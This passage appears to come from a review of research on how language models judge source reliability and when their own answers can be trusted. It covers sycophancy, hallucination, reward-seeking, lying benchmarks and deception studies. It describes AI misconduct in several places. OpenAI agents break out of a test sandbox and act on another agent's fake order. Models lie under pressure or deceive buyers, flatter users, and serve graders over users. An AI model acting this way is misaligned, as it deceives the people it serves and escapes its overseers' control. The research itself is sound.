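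The model also doesn't seem to keep a record of which source each claim came from. In the standard version of the experiment, a probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias when the model was answering a question about it. Without such a record, the model couldn't go back and discount everything a source had said if that source later turned out to be lying, as a person can. These results come from toy data, with tags that are far easier to detect than the signs of a careless or dishonest writer.

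### Truthful and untruthful personas

Real text is seldom labelled as reliable or unreliable, but its style and context can hint at which it is. Andreas describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers online. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts gave any information about the test questions.

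In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) explain such results with the "persona hypothesis". Writers who tend to be truthful share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a truthful "persona", infer which persona is likely to have produced a passage, and continue the passage as that persona would.

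They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. From its activations after it had read a question, but before it had begun to answer, a probe could predict with up to about 70 per cent accuracy whether the answer would be truthful. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the others:

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automated grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | A separate set of misconceptions, human graders |
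|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |

The questions were mostly unrelated, so the model could not have learned the new answers from the old ones. Training on two sets of ordinary trivia didn't make it more truthful, which suggests that practice at answering questions didn't cause the improvement either.

Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to reject whatever a question took for granted, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct reply. On the separate set of misconceptions, true answers raised the score by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error, so truthfulness may not have carried over. False answers lowered the score by 23 points, which clearly shows that untruthfulness did.

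Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial arithmetic in which every operator has a true meaning and a false one. In one version, some agents usually used the true meanings and others the false ones. In another, each agent was right about a different mixture of operators. Small models trained on the first version correctly extended an agent's habits to an operator they had never seen that agent use. Models trained on the second showed no clear pattern, although they too had seen the true meaning of every operator. This supports the idea that models can treat truthfulness as a single trait only if truthful sources resemble each other.

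In the version with personas, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever agent was "speaking". The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent. If larger models do the same, they may have computed the true answer even when they give a false one.

Anthropic's persona selection model, from 2026, applies a similar idea to AI assistants. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This extends the persona hypothesis, which is about how a model predicts other people's text, to how a model's own answers generalise. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would reply that way, so training on false answers about one topic would make the model more likely to answer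 as a dishonest or ignorant character on other topics. The results with Alpaca fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the model learned a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with questions.

### Honesty, or something that goes with it?

None of these experiments separates a liar from someone who is mistaken. In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, a random line could come from either. The unreliable tag could mark a dishonest source or a careless one, and Joshi and colleagues' untruthful agents might sincerely believe the false meanings. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, "true" also means only the most frequent answer in the training data. Such a model would treat a writer who sincerely disagreed with everyone else as untruthful, and one who repeated a popular myth without believing it as truthful.

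Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features their probes and training picked up, or whether those features are actually related to truth. They thought the probe given only the question was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

A clean test would use sources whose honesty and accuracy differ, like Laplace's witness who is both mistaken and lying, and so tells the truth by accident. If a model represented honesty rather than just accuracy, its activations for that witness should be closer to those for other liars than to those for accurate, honest sources.

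Training a model to predict the next word may do little to teach it this distinction. If the lying seller and the ignorant seller described earlier are equally common, knowing which one is answering does not improve a model's predictions on questions about floods. It lowers the model's loss by about 0.03 bits on a question about the boiler's age, if the model already knows that age. The reduction is about 0.24 bits when an earlier buyer did pull out after a survey and the question is whether that happened, because only the lying seller would deny it. Separating dishonesty from ignorance therefore improves predictions most when the training text contains many cases like the last one, in which a writer plainly knew the truth and had a reason to hide it, and the facts appear elsewhere in the text.

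## Do language models discount claims from interested sources?

When people ask an AI assistant whether a product is worth buying, the assistant may have only a sales page or a sponsored review to go on. To use either well, it has to allow for what the author stood to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether language models do this. The last experiment used real advertisements.

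### When the prompt states the motive

In the first experiment, as in the online one described earlier, Player 2 made a guess and then saw either Player 1's advice or Player 1's actual answer, here called "spied". The players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. Player 1 saw easy images, and Player 2 saw hard ones with the same answers. The payoffs ranged from cooperative, where both players won if either was right, to competitive, where only the more accurate one won. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

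Like people, both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and further when the payoffs were cooperative. When they reasoned in writing before answering, they moved more in every condition, even towards advice that a rival might have faked. With written reasoning, they moved over 60 per cent of the way in three cases out of four, while people moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards a spied answer.

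In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten models Oktar and colleagues' vignettes about credit cards, houses and prescriptions. Each model rated the recommended option for each of the sixteen combinations of speaker and reward. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each reward was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and reward ratings into Oktar and colleagues' formula and correlated the formula's predictions with the model's ratings of the option. A high correlation means that the model combined its opinions of the speaker and the reward sensibly, whether or not those opinions were right.

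| Language model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The three smallest models did badly. Surprisingly, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the large models that don't. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the formula was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

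The vignettes made the task easy because the prompt stated the reward and each model rated all sixteen combinations in one conversation, where little else changed. A correlation also shows only whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model could score 0.9 and still believe every salesman too much.

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-teaching version of the task, in which tutors with different motives recommend translations. It reports that telling models to reason about the tutor's aims raised their correlation with people to 0.96. But its 30 correlations for models without that prompt match Wu and colleagues' figures to the third decimal place. The two tasks are supposed to be different and would hardly produce the same 30 numbers, so this study can't count as independent evidence. It also used the same ten models, so it can't show whether newer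 ones are more vigilant.

### Real advertisements

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos and removed the product names. Using four kinds of prompt, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rate the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The twelve correlations with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 and averaged 0.06.

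They then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All twelve correlations rose, eight of them statistically significantly, and the average reached 0.18. The largest rise, from −0.01 to 0.31, was for GPT-4o answering a user without written reasoning. Even with this sentence, the models did worse on long passages. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the passages and about zero for the longest.

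Part of the drop from the vignettes may be due to the design. Every channel had a sponsor, whereas the credit card bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000, so differences in incentive were less likely to affect the ratings. The passages also describe the products, and a sensible listener would use that information. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the models were responding to signs of a channel's competence, which the formula does not include. Without people's ratings of the same passages, it is hard to tell how poor a correlation of 0.06 is.

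All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since released several generations of successors.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. The agents had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses, pick the best of four real online listings without falling for a scam, and choose which of four code changes repaired a security flaw. Before each decision, another model, GPT-5, gave them a "suggestion" as an outside adviser. GPT-5 knew the right answer and had secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

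Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67 to 74 per cent. Helpful advice raised the overall average to 91 per cent, and malicious advice cut success by 41 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. There were only four website tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked about it. In another version, each model first rated the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but are too trusting to do so. The question may also have prompted the models to make an evaluation they would not otherwise have made, just as asking people whether a statement is a lie makes them consider the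 possibility.

They also found no statistically significant correlation between how well models did without advice and how well they did under malicious advice (0.28 across 18 combinations of model and type of task). But with so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the six models' average scores were only seven points apart. It is therefore still unclear whether more capable models are more vigilant.

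Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's message away from the model that makes the agent's own choice. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends, a second rates that action without seeing the message, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The harness starts with a trust of 0.5 in the adviser and updates it by a softened form of Bayes' rule. With the researchers' settings, a first piece of advice rated *v* changes trust to

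0.5 + 0.25*v*² if *v* is positive, or 0.5 − 0.25*v*² if it is negative

If the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when this trust exceeds the agent's estimated success rate without advice. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time will therefore reject a first suggestion unless it rates the suggestion above 0.89, so it will turn down a lot of good advice.

The harness raised success by 36 points when advice was malicious but lowered it by 17 points when advice was helpful. The warning raised it by 18 points and lowered it by 16. If all failures are equally bad, the harness is worth using only when more than about 32 per cent of advisers are malicious, and the warning only when more than about 46 per cent are.

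An incident in July 2026 prompted this work. During security tests, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code without asking whether the sender had any authority to give the order.

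### Unreliable documents

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They labelled each document with a web address or "unknown" and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The ranges below are the error rates for 4chan (an anonymous forum), fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing, the three least reliable kinds of source.

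| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only relevant source is unreliable | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose the reliable source when two sources disagree | 10–28% | 3–16% | 1–28% |
| Leave the unreliable source out of a summary | 20–46% | 5–25% | 41–56% |

OpenAI's o3 usually preferred the reliable document when it had both, so it could tell them apart. When it had only the unreliable document, it repeated that document's claims almost every time. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction was not a factual source, but it then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

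Reasoning models made fewer mistakes than other models when sources disagreed, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. This may be because the prompt here included instructions on what to look for, and written reasoning gave the models a chance to apply them. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones in the same family.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models are poor at this because their training text mixes sources without labelling where each document came from. A model then has to distinguish sources mainly by style. It also seldom sees two documents on the same subject together, which would help it notice contradictions. Ahdritz and Kleiman propose adding labels such as web addresses to the training text. This proposal fits the experiment with aliases, in which a meaningless tag made a model learn more from one source than another. But missing labels better explain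 why a model might fail to recognise an unreliable source than why it uses one it has just called unreliable.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, even though repetition added no evidence. The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer significantly contradicted the model's choices between claims.

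Ranking sources by status does not account for their interests. A government agency is a good source for a person's date of birth but may be a poor one for its own mistakes. Schuster and colleagues made the conflicting facts equally plausible and gave no source a stake in them, so their experiment did not require models to make this distinction.

### Motives that nobody mentions

Outside experiments, interested sources seldom state their motives, so listeners have to infer them, and language models seem to infer bad ones less often than people do. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models broadly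 agreed with people about how good the doctor's character was in each case, but not about his motives. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.1 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.9 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.1 points lower.

A model might detect hostile motives but have learned in training not to mention them. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this on Gemma 4 12B. They trained probes on short texts that state why someone acted, then applied them to the model's activations just before it rated the doctor. They put the probe readings and the ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state a contrasting one. When the doctor reported his colleague to the clinic, the results were:

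| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two bad motives, the probe readings and the model's ratings were too close to tell apart, so the probes found no sign of suspicion beyond what the ratings showed. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the readings. When Wu and Shi shifted the activations towards hostility or self-interest, the ratings of both rose to about the human level, which suggests that the model uses what the probes detect.

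Gemma could attribute malice if the story gave a motive for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explained his behaviour in their own words, and 9 to 16 per cent of their answers mentioned a wish to harm his colleagues, depending on what he did. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's answers did, but this rose to between 55 and 93 per cent after the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge.

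Four newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated the doctor's motives more charitably than people did when he reported the fraud. Wu and Shi couldn't read these models' activations, so the cause may be different. A probe of this kind can also miss information that a model stores in another form. The charitable ratings aren't necessarily mistaken, because the doctor is fictional and people may be too suspicious of him. Charity becomes a problem when a source has a hidden motive that nobody has told the model about.

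A listener can sometimes infer such a motive from what the source has done before. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the moves of players with motives such as greed or aversion to risk. The best models were nearly as accurate as people, but they didn't improve over the rounds. They also failed to recognise a player's motives and use them to predict the same player's moves in a different game. A forecaster who knew how people generally play but learned nothing about the individual player would produce the same pattern.

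Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, got better results from GPT-5. In their version of the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer, played by an adaptive algorithm, decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 scored about as well as people in this game and better than people at rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted to opponents who reasoned to different depths. Older models scored higher in the inspection game when asked to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8.

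However, a higher payoff doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although the model's predictions of the opponent were worse than chance.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4's ability to infer an opponent's beliefs separately from its ability to act on them. The model played hide-and-seek against algorithms whose beliefs the researchers could calculate exactly. It chose the best action in 96 per cent of decisions when told what its opponent currently believed, and in 67 per cent when not told, though these figures come from only 54 decisions. When it had to estimate the opponent's beliefs from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than a constant answer of 50 per cent. By analogy, a model might make good use of being told that a seller gains by denying floods,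 but fail to infer this from her earlier answers.

### Where vigilance fails

Vigilance can fail because a model lacks information about the source's motive, because it doesn't use the information it has, or because other details distract it. The evidence for distraction is the weakest, because it comes mainly from Wu and colleagues' comparison of short and long advertisements, and the longer ones may also contain more real information about the product.

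There is better evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have, since they acted on advice they could rate as harmful and repeated documents they could identify as unreliable. Warning them is only a partial remedy. In Robinson and colleagues' tests, the warning about manipulation recovered 25 to 28 points on the listings and websites but less than one point on the code, where the harness recovered 22. False claims about code may persuade even a model that has been warned, which would explain why it helps to make the choice without reading them. Robinson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they attribute the failures in general to naive trust.

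A prompt can fix inattention more easily than missing knowledge. A sentence about incentives can direct a model's attention to a sponsor that the text mentions, but if the text doesn't disclose the sponsor, the model needs other evidence, such as who owns the website or what the author recommended before.

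## When can an AI system's own answers be believed?

Someone who asks a language model a question is in much the same position as the house buyer. She has to allow for what the source knows, what it gains by giving one answer over another, and whether it would deceive her. Researchers can learn things about a model that no buyer could learn about a seller, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times and inspect its internal activations. But it is less clear what "gain" and "deceive" mean for a model, whose closest equivalent to an incentive is whatever earned a reward in training.

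### Does it know, and does it admit when it doesn't?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, from a firm that compares AI models. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

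It leaves out correct answers. The two OpenAI figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. Most of the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and the figure for Carbon at medium effort comes from the benchmark's own page. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

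| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The table's figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. The two shares can differ widely. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent of the questions wrong and leave about 9 per cent unanswered. That 12 per cent is 57 per cent of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but only 13 per cent of the questions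 it answers.

A model with a much lower hallucination rate can be a much worse source. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 8 per cent. If such a model knew the answer to one question in ten, it would answer about 7 per cent of the questions wrongly, and 42 per cent of the answers it gave would be wrong. The hallucination rate matters most when a question is so obscure that the model probably doesn't know the answer. For an ordinary question, how much the model knows matters at least as much.

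The rate also doesn't show whether an answer is a guess or a confident mistake. A model that has absorbed a common misconception will state it without guessing, just as an honest seller may be wrong about her own basement.

Models have become much better at this kind of test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable's net score of 67 understates the progress.

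In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would guess. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text. A model that has learned only to predict text will get many of these wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers judge their models mostly by benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

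Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score depends on the marking:

| Marking | Guesses when unsure | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 68 | 60 |
| 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for no answer | 36 | 60 |

Under the first rule a guess can't lose points, so a developer choosing between two versions of the model would pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model must be before it answers. At a threshold of *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50 per cent, as in Artificial Analysis's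 net score, and nine points at 90 per cent.

The argument explains why models often guess, but the differences between companies suggest that guessing isn't inevitable. Google's models decline far more often than OpenAI's when they can't answer correctly. Caution also has a drawback, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have got right.

### What did training reward?

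Companies also train assistants by having raters compare two answers to the same prompt and making answers like the preferred one more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, relay this as the likely reason assistants often side with a user's belief over the truth.

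*ELEPHANT* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured social sycophancy in 11 models. The researchers took moral conflicts between two people and asked each model for its view twice, once from each person's side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both people they were not in the wrong. Such answers depend on who is asking, so they can't be used to judge who is right. Newer models don't always do better on sycophancy tests. In November 2025, xAI reported sycophancy rates of 19 and 23 per cent for two versions of Grok 4.1, up from 7 per cent for Grok 4.

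A sycophantic model's agreement is weaker evidence once the user has told it what she thinks. Suppose that a model confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones when it doesn't know the user's opinion, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9. If she says she believes the claim, it confirms 98 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, and the ratio falls to just under 2. But a "no" becomes stronger evidence, with a ratio of 25 against the claim instead of 9, just as a friend's advice against a credit card is more convincing if he would have earned a commission on it. It is therefore better to ask a model before telling it what one thinks.

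A model that passes one test of sycophancy may fail another. Mahadik and Skapars trained classifiers on the activations of two small Llama models to detect sycophantic answers from five datasets. The datasets fell into two clusters. A classifier trained on one dataset worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on those outside it, so "sycophancy" may cover at least two different behaviors.

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's answers, so the model can learn to please the grader as well as raters. What earns a high score usually overlaps with what users and developers want. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training,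 and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

We can tell whether a model serves its grader or its user only when the two want different answers. Testing such cases is like swapping the sponsors of the paid sources described earlier. If the model serves the grader, we should believe it only about things the grader could check. A model whose arithmetic was marked against an answer key was rewarded for correct arithmetic. If the same grader judged its research summaries by how thorough they looked, the model was rewarded for looking thorough, so its good record in arithmetic is little evidence that its summaries are accurate.

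Answers that nobody grades are harder to predict. A model might carry on as it did in training, out of something like habit, treat every user as a possible grader, or do something else once it infers that no reward is at stake. We can't tell from its graded answers which of these is true. The finding also comes from one training run, without the safety training that released models receive. The researchers had told the models what the grader would reward, which a model would normally have to infer.

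In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one user's judgement rather than a measurement.

### False statements and false beliefs

A model that guesses or flatters may say false things without contradicting anything it would say elsewhere. To test for lying, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to supply it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes each example in the benchmark as a proposition, the correct answer, a prompt that pressures the model to lie and another prompt that elicits its belief. The pressure prompt might ask the model to handle publicity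 for a company and then have a journalist ask about a product recall.

If the model's answer under pressure contradicts its answer to the neutral prompt, MASK counts a lie. The correct answer serves only to measure accuracy. Suppose that the product was in fact recalled:

| Recalled? Neutral prompt | Recalled? Under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest and accurate |
| No | No | Honest but mistaken |
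| Yes | No | A lie |
| No | Yes | A lie that happens to be true |

An ordinary accuracy test would mark the second model's answer under pressure wrong and the fourth model's right, although only the fourth model is lying. Like Laplace's witness who is both mistaken and dishonest, the fourth model gives a correct answer that it believes is false.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Consistent with this, xAI later reported that Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of MASK examples and that the two versions of its successor, Grok 4.1, lied in 46 and 49 per cent.

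MASK depends on the neutral answer being sincere. A model that had learned to deny something in every setting would give the same false answer to both prompts and be scored as honest. A model asked to play a publicist may say false things much as an actor does, and it isn't obvious that a user who asks it a plain question should expect the same.

### What besides a false answer shows deception?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit or hide the trade. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and hide it. Anyone who judged only by the output would call this deceitful, but the program didn't select concealment for its effect on anyone.

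Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents what the system knows and is intended both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. To show deceit, a researcher has to establish that the hidden knowledge or choice existed before anyone asked about it, that the model preferred the false answer, and that it did so because the answer would mislead. To claim that the model is an agent with its own deceptive aims, the researcher also has to show where those aims came from. Shkolnikov ran experiments on each step with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

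The models first had to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and left the model in the same state, so no run could contain a hidden choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models named options spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A model that gives different answers therefore needn't be lying about its choice, because it may never have made one. Its explanations are no better as evidence, because the models gave reasons that fitted the option they had named, even though they had not chosen it beforehand.

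A false answer may also be an accident of sampling. Language models usually pick each word at random, according to the probabilities they have computed. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. They mostly gave the true answer a higher probability. But in the cases where the sampling settings left the false answer possible (123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen), about one sampled answer in five was false. Asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces such errors, but it doesn't help if the model gives the false answer a higher probability. If each answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, the majority of five answers will be false only 6 per cent of the time.

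To test whether misleading the listener was part of the reason, Shkolnikov had the models play Alpha, a trading system that has used an insider tip and must report to a manager called Amy. In some versions Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't deceive her. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model's answer can depend on whether it would mislead someone. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

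Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip with prompts that also told it how. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models didn't simply work out the strategy from the goal. When they concealed the tip without instructions, they may have picked up the idea from their training text. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive aim that originated in the model.

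That last requirement is stricter than a listener needs. A buyer who relies on a false answer about the basement is no better off if the seller was reading from her agent's script. But the origin of the aim matters for prediction, because an aim from the prompt may disappear when the prompt changes, while one from training may appear with any prompt.

Models sometimes deceive without being told to. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five situations that give a model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, the model is selling a used car and knows about defects that the buyer doesn't. In another, it is a financial adviser who earns the highest commission on the worst product. The researchers collected cases in which the same model, given exactly the same situation, was honest in one attempt and deceptive in another.

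The researchers then looked for the point in the model's written reasoning at which it became committed to deceiving. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. Across four models, between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive attempts contained a single sentence that raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first such sentence came somewhat over halfway through the reasoning. Human readers predicted deception in 26 per cent of examples when they saw the reasoning up to just before that sentence, and in 79 per cent when the sentence was included.

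Not all of these cases would pass Shkolnikov's tests. In one of the five situations, the model guides someone through a maze and earns money for each instruction. The researchers count any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so a model that simply misread the maze would count as deceptive too. The car sale is more convincing because the seller has a list of the car's defects.

### How a truth probe works

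If a model's answers may be insincere, researchers can look for what it takes to be true in its activations instead. A truth probe is the usual tool. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They fed each statement to the model and recorded its activations at the last token, which form a long list of numbers *x*. They then fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

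σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

came out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here *w* · *x* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Once fitted, the probe can score statements that nobody has labelled. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

One study tested whether a model that plays a character comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Either a description of the character or further training on 300 answers in character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B play the part. After the further training, the model identified itself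 as the character 98 per cent of the time.

They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They also tried a deeper form of character training, which starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview and includes having the model describe itself as that character. To see how firmly the models held to false claims, the researchers put one in the model's mouth and either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The results for Llama were:

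| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on answers in character said what Darwin would have said, but it usually backed down when challenged, and the probe's readings of the period falsehoods hardly changed. The misaligned Llama's readings changed far more, although it gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions. How often a model says something strange is therefore a poor guide to how much has changed inside it. If a model in character defends the aether, a user can probably get a sound answer by asking it to drop the role, but a misaligned model may have no role to drop.

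The figures of 0.05 and 0.28 come from different sets of statements. The first is for period falsehoods, and the second is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. The misaligned model's defence and reasoning rates cover an even wider range of topics. Any kind of training may shift a model on claims about atrocities more easily than on claims about physics.

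It is also unclear what the probe measures. The period falsehoods scored 0.43 after training on answers in character, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, although the average false statement scores 0. The model may treat these claims as partly true because many old books assert them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and say that they use "belief" only as shorthand. As explained earlier, a model can learn to separate true from false statements because true ones tend to appear together, so the distinction it learns may reflect little more than which statements are commonly made.

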